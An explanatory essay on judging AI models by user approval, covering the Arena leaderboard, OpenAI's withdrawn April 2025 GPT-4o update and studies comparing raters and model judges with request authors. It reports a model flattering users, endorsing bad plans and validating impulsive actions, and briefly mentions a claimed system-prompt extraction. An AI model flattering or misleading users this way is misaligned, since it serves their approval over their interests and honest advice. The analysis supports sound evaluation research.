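The Arena's voters choose to visit a site for comparing chatbots. Some presumably bring questions from their work, but others probably bring riddles to see which model fails. A person testing a riddle knows what they meant by it, so their vote is still valid for that prompt. But a developer can learn little from it about whether the model will draft a decent letter to a landlord.

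In November 2025, the Arena classed about a third of its prompts as hard and only 5.5% as expert-level, according to its *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026). The operators now filter out requests that ask a text model for a picture. They also remove votes from people with statistically anomalous voting patterns, on the grounds that such votes don't depend on the quality of the responses.

Most visitors can only judge what they see on the page. Someone who asks for a marathon training plan votes before following it, and someone who asks for code may vote before running it. Confident errors can therefore win votes on the Arena, as they did with paid raters, unless the voter already knows the answer.

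Since March 2026 the Arena has interrupted 10% of its ordinary one-model chats with a battle between two randomly chosen models, and since May it has counted the votes from these battles. The prompts come with earlier conversation, tend to be longer and harder, and are more often about coding, so they probably resemble real work more closely. Voters in these battles also showed new biases, favouring the response on the left and models from the company whose model they had been chatting with. The operators estimate both effects and remove them from the ratings.

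The Arena also changed its video leaderboards in 2026. People on its Discord server could previously vote on videos that someone else had requested. Since moving video battles to its website, the Arena has accepted votes only from the person who wrote the prompt.

### When both responses are bad

A rating compares models with one another, so it can't show whether the responses in a battle were good. Votes for "both are bad" show this roughly. Across the whole Arena, visitors chose that option in 19.4% of battles in May 2023 and 20.6% in August 2024, though models had improved a great deal in between. Chen, Zheng and Zhu estimate that an average model from the end of that period would score about 78% against one from the beginning.

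The researchers attribute this to rising standards. Their study covers 1.26 million votes on pairs of models that did not change during the period. In the fourteen pairs compared often in both years, "both are bad" rose from 15.5% of votes in 2023 to 23.3% in 2024. As far as the researchers could track voters by network address, the same people became harsher over time. Yet among votes that picked a winner, the stronger model in each pair won about the same share in 2024 as in 2023.

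Visitors may also have started asking harder questions. The rise persisted when the researchers controlled for language, topic and seven labels of difficulty, but their data did not include the prompts, so they can't rule this out completely. In either case, a developer can't attribute the difference between this year's satisfaction score and last year's to a change in the model. For a fair comparison, the same users need to rate the old and new models in the same period.

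### Adjusting for style

In August 2024 the operators began to adjust ratings for the style of responses. LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024) describes a regression like the one AlpacaEval uses for length, but which also includes the number of headings, bold phrases and lists. Length had by far the largest coefficient, at 0.249, followed by lists at 0.031. The table shows how the adjustment changed some models' ranks.

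| Model | Unadjusted | Length only | Formatting only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-4o (latest) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 6 | 5 | 4 | 4 |
| GPT-4o mini | 6 | 8 | 11 | 11 |
| Grok-2 mini | 6 | 15 | 15 | 18 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 16 | 14 | 8 | 10 |

Two small models fell well below larger ones they had matched or beaten. The models' ratings are close together, so a fall of twelve places can represent a fairly modest number of points.

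Adjusting the ratings for length is harder to justify here than with a model judge, because the people who preferred longer responses also wrote the prompts. LMSYS also acknowledges that its analysis can't separate the effect of length from that of better content, such as worked reasoning. The unadjusted rating is closer to what visitors liked, but the adjusted one is more useful to someone who plans to tell the model how long its responses should be or suspects a developer of padding them.

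The 2024 adjustment would have offset only part of the experimental Maverick's style because it did not cover emoticons. The right adjustment also depends on the task. In August 2025 the operators reported that style affected votes differently when models searched the web, and they returned to unadjusted ratings on the search leaderboard while they studied why.

### Rules and standing in late 2026

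Arena's current rules, in *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, address what happened with Maverick. The leaderboard lists only models that are generally available to the public. A developer that launches a model on Arena up to two weeks before its general release must confirm in writing that the Arena version and the released version are identical. Arena removes the model if they differ.

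The rules do less to limit selection among variants. Developers can still test several variants under codenames and receive the results privately. Singh and colleagues had asked the Arena to publish every score and to set a public limit, such as three variants at a time. The Arena has done neither, but it marks a privately tested model's score as "preliminary" until the model has enough new votes. The new votes correct for a lucky early score, if readers wait for the final one, but they don't show how many variants a developer tried before finding one that visitors liked.

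The Arena has also become a business. *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the Arena's paid evaluation service reached $100 million in annualised revenue by June 2026. If the companies it ranks are among the customers, the Arena has a commercial reason to keep them happy, so it matters more that outsiders can recalculate the ratings. The Arena publishes its ranking code and part of its data.

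The Arena has also started to measure what users do, in addition to how they vote. Agent Arena, which opened in June 2026, ranks models on longer tasks, using signs such as whether the user downloads the file the model produces, expresses disapproval or has to correct the model. Its steerability score at first counted only whether a model fixed a mistake after the user pointed it out, so a model got no credit for understanding a request the first time and had more chances to earn credit if it kept misunderstanding. In September 2026 the Arena changed the score to include turns where the user had nothing to correct.

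## The GPT-4o update of April 2025: user approval against expert reading

A company that runs a chatbot can collect votes like the Arena's from its own users on their everyday requests. OpenAI did this before it updated GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, in April 2025. Users in the test liked the new version, so OpenAI released it to everyone. The company withdrew the update within days because the model flattered people and endorsed bad ideas.

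OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), published on 2 May, gives the company's account of the update. OpenAI began the rollout on Thursday 24 April and completed it the next day. By Sunday it had decided something was wrong, and that night it changed the system prompt, the instructions ChatGPT receives before every conversation. On Monday 28 April it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day. OpenAI said the update had validated doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions, as well as flattering people. When one user jokingly asked whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, ChatGPT replied that it "has potential", according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries's New York Times investigation, *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (2025).

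### Four checks before release

OpenAI checked the update in four ways.

| Check | What OpenAI looked at | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Offline evaluations | Scores on fixed sets of prompts, covering maths, coding, chat and personality | Generally good |
| Expert spot checks | How the model felt to staff who design its behaviour | Some thought it slightly off |
| Safety evaluations | Mostly harm by malicious users, plus answers on topics such as suicide | OpenAI reports no failure |
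| Small A/B tests | Feedback and behaviour of a small number of users | Users seemed to like it |

An A/B test gives a random sample of users the new version while others keep the old one. Because the assignment is random, a difference between the groups too big to be luck must come from the model. OpenAI didn't publish the size of its test, but a test with 100,000 users in each group could have detected a change of about half a percentage point in the share who came back the next day.

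OpenAI used three kinds of signal. Users could choose to rate a single response with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. In side-by-side comparisons, they picked one of two responses, as on the Arena. Usage patterns, such as how often people returned, recorded behavior rather than opinions. Four employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that users preferred the responses of the winning candidate, which staff called HH, and were more likely to come back to it daily.

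None of these signals records the user's reason. Someone may return every day because ChatGPT solves their problems or because it tells them they are brilliant, and the dashboard would show the same daily visits in both cases.

### The same approval in training and testing

The update also added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the model's training. OpenAI trains its models by scoring their responses on several reward signals, such as correctness and safety, and making high-scoring responses more likely. In *Sycophancy and the art of the model*, Lambert (2025) infers that OpenAI built a reward model to predict whether a user would click thumbs-up or thumbs-down.

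OpenAI believes that its changes together weakened its main reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check". An invented example shows how this could happen. Suppose someone asks ChatGPT about putting their savings into the cereal café. A candid response scores 0.8 on the main signal and 0.5 on predicted thumbs, while a flattering one scores 0.6 and 0.9. If thumbs have a weight w in the total, training favours flattery when

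$$0.6(1-w) + 0.9w > 0.8(1-w) + 0.5w, \quad \text{which requires } w > \tfrac{1}{3}$$

With a weight of 20%, the candid response still wins. At 40% it loses, although nobody at the company has decided to reward flattery.

OpenAI then runs an A/B test on the flattering model and again counts users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Using these ratings for both training and testing would be reasonable if they reflected only how well a response served the user. If people also click thumbs-up because a response flatters them, training makes the model more flattering and the test counts this as an improvement. This can happen even if the testers are not the people whose ratings trained the model, as long as both groups like praise. OpenAI's researchers had a similar problem in 2019, when Ziegler and colleagues used the same workforce to train and evaluate a summariser.

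OpenAI had trained on user preferences before April. Low (2025), in *As Google Gains In AI, OpenAI Is Racing To Fend It Off*, reposts a Wall Street Journal report that the company trained GPT-4o on users' preferences in side-by-side comparisons, which ChatGPT showed millions of times a day. OpenAI also calculated an internal "win rate" from similar comparisons. People who worked on the model told the newspaper that early versions trained heavily on these preferences barely improved on science or reasoning tests but did far better than expected on the Arena.

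Thumbs data may not have been the only cause. OpenAI initially thought that several changes, including better use of ChatGPT's memory of past conversations, had each looked beneficial alone but may have caused the problem when combined. The system prompt may also have contributed. Fortune (2025) reports that a hacker claimed to have extracted it and found an instruction to "try to match the user's vibe".

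### The testers who thought something was off

OpenAI then had to decide whether to hold back the update because some expert testers had doubts, even though it had scored well and users liked it. The company launched it and said a week later that this had been "the wrong call". Willison (2025) thinks OpenAI's biggest mistake was trusting automated evaluations and A/B tests over the judgment of people who had tried the model by hand.

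Accounts differ on how specific those doubts were. OpenAI said that its hands-on testers had not explicitly flagged sycophancy and that some were more concerned about tone and style. But Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone found HH too eager to validate users with over-the-top language. Three employees said the team had set up a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy.

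The employees were speaking months later, after the fault was widely known, and OpenAI had an interest in making the warning sound vague. Both accounts could be partly true if the team discussed sycophancy but never recorded it as a formal objection. If the testers did name sycophancy, OpenAI could have tested for it before launch. It would probably have been enough to send each version a few hundred messages describing bad plans and count how often it praised them.

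The episode shows that reading responses by hand can expose a fault that no metric tracks. Lambert says OpenAI checked hundreds of signals, but none of its release evaluations measured sycophancy, so good scores on them were not evidence that the model wasn't sycophantic.

### How often testers' unease is right

The GPT-4o update is one case, so it can't show that companies should generally trust their testers over their metrics. It also can't support the claim Lambert quotes from Jeff Bezos, the founder of Amazon: "When the data and the anecdotes disagree, the anecdotes are usually right."

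OpenAI had released five major updates to GPT-4o in ChatGPT over the previous year. It hasn't said how many of them made testers uneasy and then turned out fine. Such false alarms don't lead to a public post-mortem. If a company withholds an update because of a tester's doubts, it doesn't find out whether users would have had a problem with it.

The rate of false alarms matters a lot. Suppose 5% of updates have a serious hidden fault, and testers feel uneasy about 80% of those and 30% of the sound ones. The chance that an update which worries them is faulty is

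$$\frac{0.05 \times 0.80}{0.05 \times 0.80 + 0.95 \times 0.30} \approx 12\%$$

So about seven in eight warnings would be false. If testers felt uneasy about only 5% of the sound updates, nearly half of their warnings would be right.

Even a 12% chance may justify a pause when hundreds of millions of people use the product and a targeted test takes a few days, but it would be a poor reason to abandon the update. A developer could find out how reliable each tester is by having testers record their concerns before they see any metrics, then checking those concerns against what happened after release.

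### What users approve of, want and need

The update won users' immediate approval, which is what a thumbs-up records. Immediate approval is different from considered intent, which is what users would say they had wanted from the response after thinking about it and learning about any errors. Both are different from users' longer-term interest, which is how their lives go as a result, whether or not they wanted the response that would help.

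Someone planning to open the cereal café might enjoy hearing that the idea is brilliant. But if they asked because they were about to spend their savings, they wanted an honest opinion, so the praise matched neither their intent nor their interests. Someone complaining about their boss after a bad day may just want ChatGPT to take their side. Agreeing then wins their approval and matches their intent, and the only remaining objection is that it may be bad for them.

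Many users may therefore have got what they wanted from the update. People in the A/B test preferred HH to the alternatives, and the public complaints came from OpenAI's most vocal users, who may not have been typical. Lambert asks whether the new version might have been far better for most interactions and unsuitable only for personal reflection and debate.

Later events strengthen this argument, although they concern GPT-4o in general rather than an update that lasted a few days. When OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with the less agreeable GPT-5 in August 2025, so many users objected that Altman restored the old model for paying subscribers. The Wall Street Journal report quoted one user who told him that the bonds people had formed with it were "a measure of success". OpenAI announced in January 2026 that it would retire GPT-4o, and Fortune (2026) reported that 0.1% of ChatGPT's users, perhaps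 100,000 people, still used it every day. These users had heard the criticism of the model and had had months to think about it. Their loyalty is better evidence of considered intent than a click, even though the group was small and unusual.

A sincere attachment can still harm the person who has it. Hill and Valentino-DeVries found nearly 50 cases of people having mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT, and three of those people died. We can't tell from these cases how often ChatGPT caused the crisis. In a month-long study of 981 people by OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, those who used ChatGPT most had the worst mental and social outcomes on average. This may be because unhappy people use it more. Even so, the result is a reason to doubt that a model is good for its users just because they return to it daily.

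This also complicates the case for asking people to judge responses to their own requests. They know what they meant, but they may also favor responses that flatter them. John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI whom Lambert quotes, thinks sycophancy probably results when the same person writes the prompt and labels the responses.

### Strangers also miss it

Outside raters don't solve the problem if they can't see it either. In *What Users Cannot See*, Chi, Ganesan and colleagues (2026) tested this with emotional support. They took 2,991 Reddit posts in which people vented or asked for advice, and had GPT-5.6 reply to each one three times: once with no special instructions, once as a close friend and once as a licensed therapist.

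Two model judges scored the replies on nine behaviours, which a statistical analysis sorted into three groups: soothing (comfort and reassurance), reframing (offering another way to see the situation) and endorsing (agreeing with the user's account of who or what is to blame). The table shows how many standard deviations each of the two roles changed the scores compared with the default.

| Role | Soothing | Reframing | Endorsing |
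|---|---|---|---|
| Friend | +0.35 | −0.08 | +0.21 |
| Therapist | +0.48 | +0.22 | −0.10 |

Both roles made the replies more comforting, but the friend took the user's side more often and the therapist less often. The differences are modest. The share of replies endorsing the user's explanation of events was 13 percentage points higher for the friend than for the therapist.

Next, 94 American adults each read one post and its three replies, without knowing which role had produced each reply. They rated the replies almost equally helpful on a scale from 0 to 4, with averages of 2.87 for the friend, 2.78 for the therapist and 2.73 for the default. They also looked for each of the nine behaviours. By majority vote, they spotted 18 of the 30 instances (60%) of endorsement that two clinically trained annotators had both marked.

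With only 30 instances, the true detection rate could be anywhere from 42% to 75%. The annotators agreed only moderately about endorsement (kappa 0.40). But both annotators agreed on these 30 instances, so the instances were presumably among the clearest, and the raters had instructions to look for exactly this behaviour, which someone clicking thumbs-up on ChatGPT does not.

The equal helpfulness ratings are weaker evidence. If the 13-point gap also held for the replies the raters saw, docking a full point for each endorsement would lower the friend's average by only 0.13, which a slightly warmer tone could offset. So raters may have noticed and disliked some endorsements without changing the overall result.

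The people who wrote the posts didn't rate anything, so the study can't show which reply they would have wanted. Some may have wanted a friend who agreed with them, and some were probably right about who had treated them badly. Chi and colleagues acknowledge that endorsement can be appropriate, and they didn't measure how anyone felt afterwards. Each model judge's ratings of endorsement agreed fairly well with the annotators' average (kappa 0.63 and 0.65), so a developer could run a similar check on thousands of responses and report the result alongside users' approval.

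### What OpenAI changed

In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would weight long-term satisfaction heavily. Asking users again a week later would better capture their considered intent, although people can stay satisfied with something that is bad for them.

In its post of 2 May, OpenAI promised to add sycophancy tests to its release process and to consider an early trial with volunteers. It also committed to blocking a launch if qualitative evidence points to problems with the model's behaviour, even when A/B tests look good. This gives testers' doubts formal weight, though the post doesn't specify how much doubt would block a launch.

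Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that the late-March version OpenAI rolled back to was also sycophantic, but that OpenAI didn't want to lose that version's gains in maths, science and coding by going back further.

Commercial pressure to improve user metrics also continued. In October 2025 the head of ChatGPT told employees that the newer, safer model wasn't connecting with users, and set a goal of 5% more daily users by the end of the year. In December Altman called for "better use of user signals" and said OpenAI should top the Arena leaderboard. The company said it had changed its training so that feedback no longer had too much influence, and that it balanced feedback with expert review.

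OpenAI says GPT-5 reduced sycophancy by more than two thirds compared with its predecessor, according to Digital Trends' *ChatGPT’s yes-man era may finally be coming to an end*. In an addendum to GPT-5's system card, OpenAI reported that an October 2025 update, developed with more than 170 mental health experts, made responses to users in distress fall short of its standards 65% to 80% less often. These are the company's own figures, but outside studies cited by Digital Trends also found improvements. One found GPT-5.2 substantially safer than GPT-4o, and another found that GPT-5.6 Sol was less likely to reinforce possible delusions.

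### Measuring sycophancy

A simple test for sycophancy is to ask a model the same question twice with opposite opinions attached. A reporter did this by hand for TechRadar's *‘ChatGPT will glaze anyone regardless’*. ChatGPT agreed with "part of that" when told that social media makes people happier, and answered "Broadly, yes" when told that it makes them lonelier. One pair of answers proves little, since the evidence might favour one side, but over hundreds of questions a sycophantic model's answers would follow the user's opinion whichever side the user took.

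*Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) used three published benchmarks that measure different kinds of sycophancy. SycEval measures how often a model abandons a correct answer when the user objects. A test by Perez and colleagues measures how often it sides with an opinion the user has stated. ELEPHANT measures social sycophancy, such as accepting a dubious premise or avoiding direct guidance to protect the user's self-image.

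Yang and colleagues tested three small open models after each stage of training to find out when models become sycophantic. The table gives the percentage of sycophantic responses after each model had learned from example answers, and again after it had also learned from preferences between responses.

| Benchmark | SmolLM3 | OLMo 3 | Tülu 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abandons a correct answer | 53.4 → 48.0 | 60.5 → 63.8 | 50.9 → 45.1 |
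| Sides with the user's opinion | 91.8 → 91.8 | 79.6 → 81.8 | 84.8 → 92.0 |
| Social sycophancy | 76.6 → 74.2 | 83.9 → 87.9 | 74.5 → 73.7 |

Training on preferences raised the score in only four of nine cases, by 4.2 points on average. The models were already sycophantic before this training, which is evidence against the common view that human preferences are the main source of sycophancy.

This doesn't rule out the thumbs data as a cause in GPT-4o's case. None of these models learned from ChatGPT users' clicks, and the effect of such a signal depends on how much weight a developer gives it. A model could learn to agree with users from example answers, then do so much more when training rewards approval too strongly.

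The scores also depend on how researchers run the test. *Are You Sure You're Sure?* (2026), an audit of SycEval, cites evidence that phrasing the user's view as a question instead of an assertion changes the result substantially. It also cites evidence that researchers often use model judges without checking them against people's perception of sycophancy. Any report that sycophancy fell by two thirds should therefore specify the test.

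A low sycophancy score isn't always good either. The same audit cites an experiment in which asking "are you sure?" led models to reverse 46% of their classifications. Some reversals may have corrected a mistake, which is why SycEval counts changes from wrong to right separately. A model that never changed its answers would have a perfect score for not abandoning correct ones, but it would also keep its wrong answers when users pointed out real errors. To show that a less sycophantic model also matches user intent better, a developer has to test whether it agrees with users when they are right.

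## Studies that ask the users themselves

Asking users directly takes longer than counting their clicks, but it can show what was wrong with a response. It also lets researchers check whether raters and model judges agree with the person who wrote the request. The InstructGPT team acknowledged that its raters could misread strangers' requests, but didn't run this check.

### Researchers with their own questions

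Personalised research reports are hard for outsiders to judge, because a report that suits one scientist may be useless to another with the same question. In *Language Models Don't Know What You Want*, Balepur, Hamada and colleagues (2026) built MyScholarQA, a tool that writes such reports. The user picks some papers, and a language model uses them to infer a profile of the user, including what they know and how they like to work. When the user asks a question, the tool proposes ways to tailor the report ("actions"), such as adding a section on metrics. The user chooses or edits these, and the tool writes the report.

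The researchers first tested the tool without users. They paired questions from an existing benchmark with sets of papers by real computer scientists, using each set to simulate a user, and had Gemini 2.5 Flash judge the results. Given the simulated user's profile, the judge chose personalised actions over generic ones in 91% to 95% of comparisons, depending on which model proposed them. The tool's reports also scored higher than those of five other systems on three of five measures.

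When five students tried an early version with their own papers, they liked about 60% of the personalised actions and about 60% of the others. This doesn't contradict the judge's result, because the judge checked which actions fitted a profile, while the students said which ones they wanted. But a developer who saw only the judge's figure might have concluded that users strongly preferred the personalised actions.

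For the main study, Balepur and colleagues hired 21 computer science researchers through Upwork, all of whom already used similar tools. Each brought five papers and three questions of their own to a 90-minute interview. They thought aloud as they corrected their profiles, chose actions and rated the reports. They gave 1,044 judgments and were satisfied 73% of the time.

One of the researchers sorted the complaints by cause, and another checked 60 of them and agreed with the first on 90%. Profiles often used the wrong technical terms, or applied a description to all of a person's work when it fit only part. Of the actions that users rejected, 44% would have narrowed the report too much and 24% were too far from the question. The most common complaint about reports was that they were too vague.

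Balepur and colleagues slightly overstate the failure of their offline tests when they say the tests missed all nine of the most common errors. One measure already showed that personalised actions conflicted with the question more often than generic ones, which looks like an early sign of the actions that strayed from the question, though the tests couldn't show how much users would mind.

### Could model judges have predicted the complaints?

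The researchers then tested whether four model judges could predict these complaints. For every output that a user disliked, the researchers added two that the same user liked, one picked at random and one as similar as possible in style. The judges received the papers and other context that the user had seen, a definition of the error in question and six worked examples, then predicted whether the user would be satisfied. None did significantly better than always answering "yes". Giving them fewer examples or removing the definitions didn't help.

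Two thirds of the test items were outputs that users liked, so always answering "yes" was right 67% of the time. Whether a judge beats that baseline depends partly on the mix of liked and disliked outputs. For example, a judge that correctly identifies 60% of disliked outputs and 75% of liked ones would be right 70% of the time on this mix. If 80% of the outputs were liked, the same judge would be right 72% of the time, while always answering "yes" would be right 80% of the time.

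| Share of outputs that users liked | Always guessing the commonest answer | Imagined judge |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 67.5% |
| 67%, as in the test | 67% | 70% |
| 73%, as in the interviews | 73% | 71% |

The judge distinguishes between outputs equally well in all three rows, but it looks good in the first, mediocre in the second and worse than useless in the third. It would still help a developer decide which outputs a person should check first.

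The tests were also small. The published percentages imply that users made 18 to 43 complaints of each type, so each error type had about 54 to 129 test items. With 54 items, a judge would need at least 43 right answers, or 80%, to do significantly better than the constant guess, and more after the correction for running many tests. So probably none of the four judges was very accurate, but a moderately useful judge could easily have failed.

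Matching liked and disliked outputs by style made the test even harder. This was sensible, since a judge might otherwise succeed just by recognising a style that users tended to dislike, but the judges' accuracy may be lower on these items than on the outputs users normally see. No human outsiders took the test, so it can't show whether people would have predicted the complaints any better.

### Writers' own emotion labels

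*Can Third-parties Read Our Emotions?* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) compared the emotions that strangers and language models saw in social media posts with those the writers reported. The 123 participants, all social media users in the United States, supplied 729 of their own posts and marked which of 27 emotions each one expressed, or chose "neutral". Six strangers and five language models then labelled each post. Three of the strangers shared the writer's age group, gender and race, and the other three differed from the writer on at least two of these.

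The researchers took the majority verdict of each group and compared it with the writer's labels. Cohen's kappa ranged from 0 to 0.45, depending on the emotion. The models matched the writer's labels better than the people did, with a median kappa of 0.32, compared with 0.28 for strangers who resembled the writer and 0.23 for those who didn't. Telling the models the writer's age, gender and race made hardly any practical difference.

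Outsiders did very well when a post contained a word or phrase like "happy" or "thank you", but badly when the feeling wasn't in the text. For example, one person wrote, "Introducing Toki!:) He's a ringneck dove", and labelled the post with love, excitement and optimism. Many of the other difficult posts were replies on Reddit, which the outsiders saw without the rest of the discussion.

This supports the general worry about raters, but the low kappas don't apply to user intent. People write requests to get something, so they have a reason to make their aim clear, whereas someone introducing a dove doesn't need readers to identify three emotions. The list also included similar emotions, such as joy and excitement, and a rater who confuses those two could still choose the right response to a request.

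The writers' labels may also be wrong. Some posts were up to a year old, and Li and colleagues found some labels that looked spurious but kept them because nobody can check what a writer felt. Even a perfect reader would disagree with labels that a writer ticked carelessly, so the kappas may slightly understate outsiders' accuracy.

### Searchers who labelled their own results

Microsoft had much better results with a model judge for its Bing search engine. Search engineers traditionally pay people to judge whether a web page is relevant to someone else's search. In *Large Language Models can Accurately Predict Searcher Preferences*, Thomas, Spielman and colleagues (2024) instead collected labels from the searchers. Employees and contractors marked results as good, neutral or bad during their normal searches, and members of the public sent feedback. This produced about 2.5 million pairs of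 results in which the searcher preferred one to the other.

The team then tried different models and prompts and chose the combination that agreed best with the searchers. The table compares this combination with Microsoft's human labellers.

| Labeller | Accuracy relative to typical crowd workers | Relative cost |
|---|---|---|
| Typical crowd workers | – | 1 |
| Best crowd workers | +19% | 5 |
| Microsoft employees | +24% | 8 |
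| GPT-4 with the chosen prompt | +28% | 1/20 |

The paper doesn't report absolute accuracies, so a 28% improvement could still leave many errors. The improvement would also be slightly overstated if the same labels were used to choose the prompt and to score it.

An experiment on public data suggests this wouldn't explain much. Thomas and colleagues used 3,000 pairs of queries and documents from TREC, a long-running series of search evaluations, in which the assessors had written the queries themselves. They tried 32 prompts. In each of 1,000 repetitions, they chose the best prompt on half the data and tested it on the other half, where it always beat the simplest prompt.

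GPT-4's agreement with the assessors depended heavily on the prompt, with kappa ranging from 0.20 to 0.64 across the 32 prompts. Just rewording the instructions in the best prompt moved kappa between 0.50 and 0.72, with no obvious reason why one wording did better. An earlier study of similar documents found a kappa of 0.52 between two groups of trained human assessors. A developer who had tried only one or two prompts might have concluded that GPT-4 judges very poorly or very well.

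### Why Bing's judge did better

The results differ partly because the studies compared models with different baselines. Thomas and colleagues showed that a model predicted searchers' preferences better than other outsiders did, while Balepur and colleagues showed that models didn't beat a constant guess. The same judge can do better than other outsiders and still not beat a constant guess. In the emotion study, for instance, the models beat the human strangers but still agreed poorly with the writers.

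Bing's task was also easier. Whether a page about the Hubble telescope covers its scientific achievements depends mostly on the page, but a scientist's acceptance of a description of their own research style depends on how they see themselves. Thomas and colleagues call their task "an easy case" in some ways, because the model had learned from web text and the queries needed no private information.

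Microsoft's judge also had more context, because the test data includes descriptions of what the searchers needed. The team expects its labels to be less accurate on ordinary queries, which lack these descriptions. But in the TREC experiment, a short description of the need raised kappa by only 0.01 on average, and a longer account of which documents should count as relevant raised it by 0.06. Telling the model to score a page's topicality and trustworthiness before scoring it overall raised kappa by 0.21. The descriptions may have added little because the queries, unlike the Brighton question, were already fairly clear.

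Calibration is probably the most important difference a developer can control. Microsoft could choose a prompt using millions of first-hand preferences. Balepur and colleagues had about a thousand judgments and used off-the-shelf judges with a handful of examples, and they suggest that a judge trained on more data from real users might do better. Nobody has tested this on research reports, so some of what those users wanted may be impossible for any judge to predict from their papers.

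Even a well-calibrated judge model needs fresh human labels. At Microsoft, trained assessors relabel a sample of the model's recent verdicts every week, and the company investigates any change in how often they disagree with the model. The relabeling serves a similar purpose to correcting a win rate for judge error, but Microsoft also uses the disagreements to improve the judge. It has also had to build harder test sets as its models improved.

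### Complaints inside conversations

Users often say what they think of a response without being asked. In *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026) used a language model to search real English conversations for such comments, in which users repeated their request, pointed out a mistake, supplied a correction or questioned the answer.

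A second model then kept only the complaints that should apply to everyone who asked the same question, 48% of the total. If someone asked for a pasta recipe and later said it should be vegan, the filter was meant to discard the comment. It would presumably also discard a reply such as "I'm at a concert until 23:30", which is the information that a judge of user intent lacks. So the study mainly covers faults that any user would want fixed.

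Two models, the large Gemini 3 Flash and the small Qwen3-8B, revised each faulty response twice, once with the user's complaint and once without. A stronger model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, read the complaint and decided whether each revision had dealt with it. In a separate test, it compared the two revisions without seeing the complaint. The researchers repeated the experiment with good responses. They planted an error in each, such as a reversed condition in a program, and wrote the complaint themselves.

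| Data and reviser | Fixed without the complaint | Fixed with the complaint | Judge's choice was correct when only the second revision fixed the fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planted errors, large model | 86% | 96% | 55% |
| Planted errors, small model | 49% | 81% | 81% |
| Real complaints, large model | 70% | 89% | 34% |
| Real complaints, small model | 26% | 53% | 54% |

Feedback helped in every case. But the title's claim that models "can not detect" this signal is too strong, because the large model fixed 70% of the real faults without being told about them. With the planted errors, some of the benefit came from a complaint that revealed the answer. When the complaint indicated only that something was wrong, the large model's success rate rose by about 3 points instead of 9.

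The last column is more worrying for anyone who relies on model judges. With real complaints and the large reviser, the judge only picked the revision that fixed the fault about a third of the time. Don-Yehiya and colleagues found more changes of substance in revisions made with feedback and more changes of style in those made without it. They think the judge was rewarding style.

The human checks firmly support only part of this. People agreed well with the judge about whether a revision had fixed a planted error (kappa 0.81), but agreement was much weaker on real complaints (kappa 0.24 on 63 examples). In many of the real cases, the revision that was supposed to fix the fault may therefore have failed to, and the judge's preference for the other one may have been justified.

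People didn't judge which revision was better overall. The researchers tried this on a small scale but found it too difficult because the responses were long and covered many subjects. Their annotators also couldn't rule out new errors in a revision. The users who had complained never saw either revision, although they were best placed to say whether it was what they had wanted.

The evidence from planted errors is better, because the researchers knew what was wrong. When the judge compared an original response with a corrupted version that differed only in the planted error, it chose the original at least 96% of the time. When it compared two full revisions by the large model, it chose the corrected one only 55% of the time. Those errors were harder ones that the large model had failed to fix by itself, but other changes in the revisions probably lowered the rate too.

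### Reading satisfaction from the next message

A developer can also use follow-up messages to measure satisfaction. Nam, Salawa and Chandra (2025), in *Reading Between the Lines*, did this at Google with an assistant that answers programmers' questions in their code editor. They sampled 372 developers, who had sent about 36,000 messages in nine weeks. A language model classified the sentiment of each follow-up message, and the researchers used it to measure satisfaction with the previous response, so "Thanks, that fixed the build error" counts as positive feedback and "this doesn't work" as negative.

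At first, the model misclassified pasted error messages as angry, so the researchers used another prompt to pick out the words the developer had written and scored only those.

About 7% of all messages were negative and 1% positive, while developers clicked thumbs-up or thumbs-down on only 0.6% of responses. Two of the researchers labelled a sample of messages by hand, and the automatic label matched theirs 75% of the time. Agreement was highest on negative messages, at 85%. Developers with more negative sentiment were slightly less likely to keep using the assistant (a correlation of 0.15).

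The larger problem is that a third of the conversations ended after one message and one response. Some of those developers presumably got what they needed, and others may have given up and asked a colleague. Suppose 80% of users who continued a conversation were satisfied. Overall satisfaction would then be 87% if everyone who left after one response was satisfied, and 54% if none of them were.

Longer conversations have a similar gap, because the last response never gets a follow-up. That response may have solved the problem or made the developer stop trying. Nam and colleagues also sampled only people who had made more than ten requests, which excluded anyone who abandoned the assistant after a few requests.

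Users who leave without replying can also distort a comparison between models. Suppose 100 people use an old model. Twenty reply with a complaint, 30 ask a neutral follow-up question and 50 leave. Another 100 people use a new model. Ten complain, and only ten ask a neutral question, because the first response already covers most of what people would have asked. Complaints have risen from 40% of replies to 50%, although half as many users complained. Dividing complaints by the number of original requests avoids this mistake, but it doesn't show whether the people who left were satisfied.

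Nam and colleagues recommend the method mainly for finding conversations worth reading, which suits it much better than producing an overall satisfaction score. A developer who wants a score could ask a random sample of users who left after one response whether the response had helped.

### The limits of request authors as judges

Interviews take time, so these studies tend to be small. The 1,044 judgments in the MyScholarQA interviews would normally give the 73% satisfaction rate a margin of about 3 points. But they came from only 21 people, and with a correlation of 0.2 between judgments by the same person, the margin grows to about 9 points. All the participants were computer scientists, and a member of the research team attended each interview, which may have made the participants more polite.

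Users' wants can also change when they see what a tool offers. One of the five students in the early study told Balepur and colleagues that the profile "captures exactly what I have in mind but haven't expressed". The profile may have described something the student already wanted, or the student may have liked the description and adopted it. Other users realised, after seeing a tool with more control than most, that they wanted still more. A rating given after such a change reflects what the user wants now, which may differ from what they wanted when they wrote the request.

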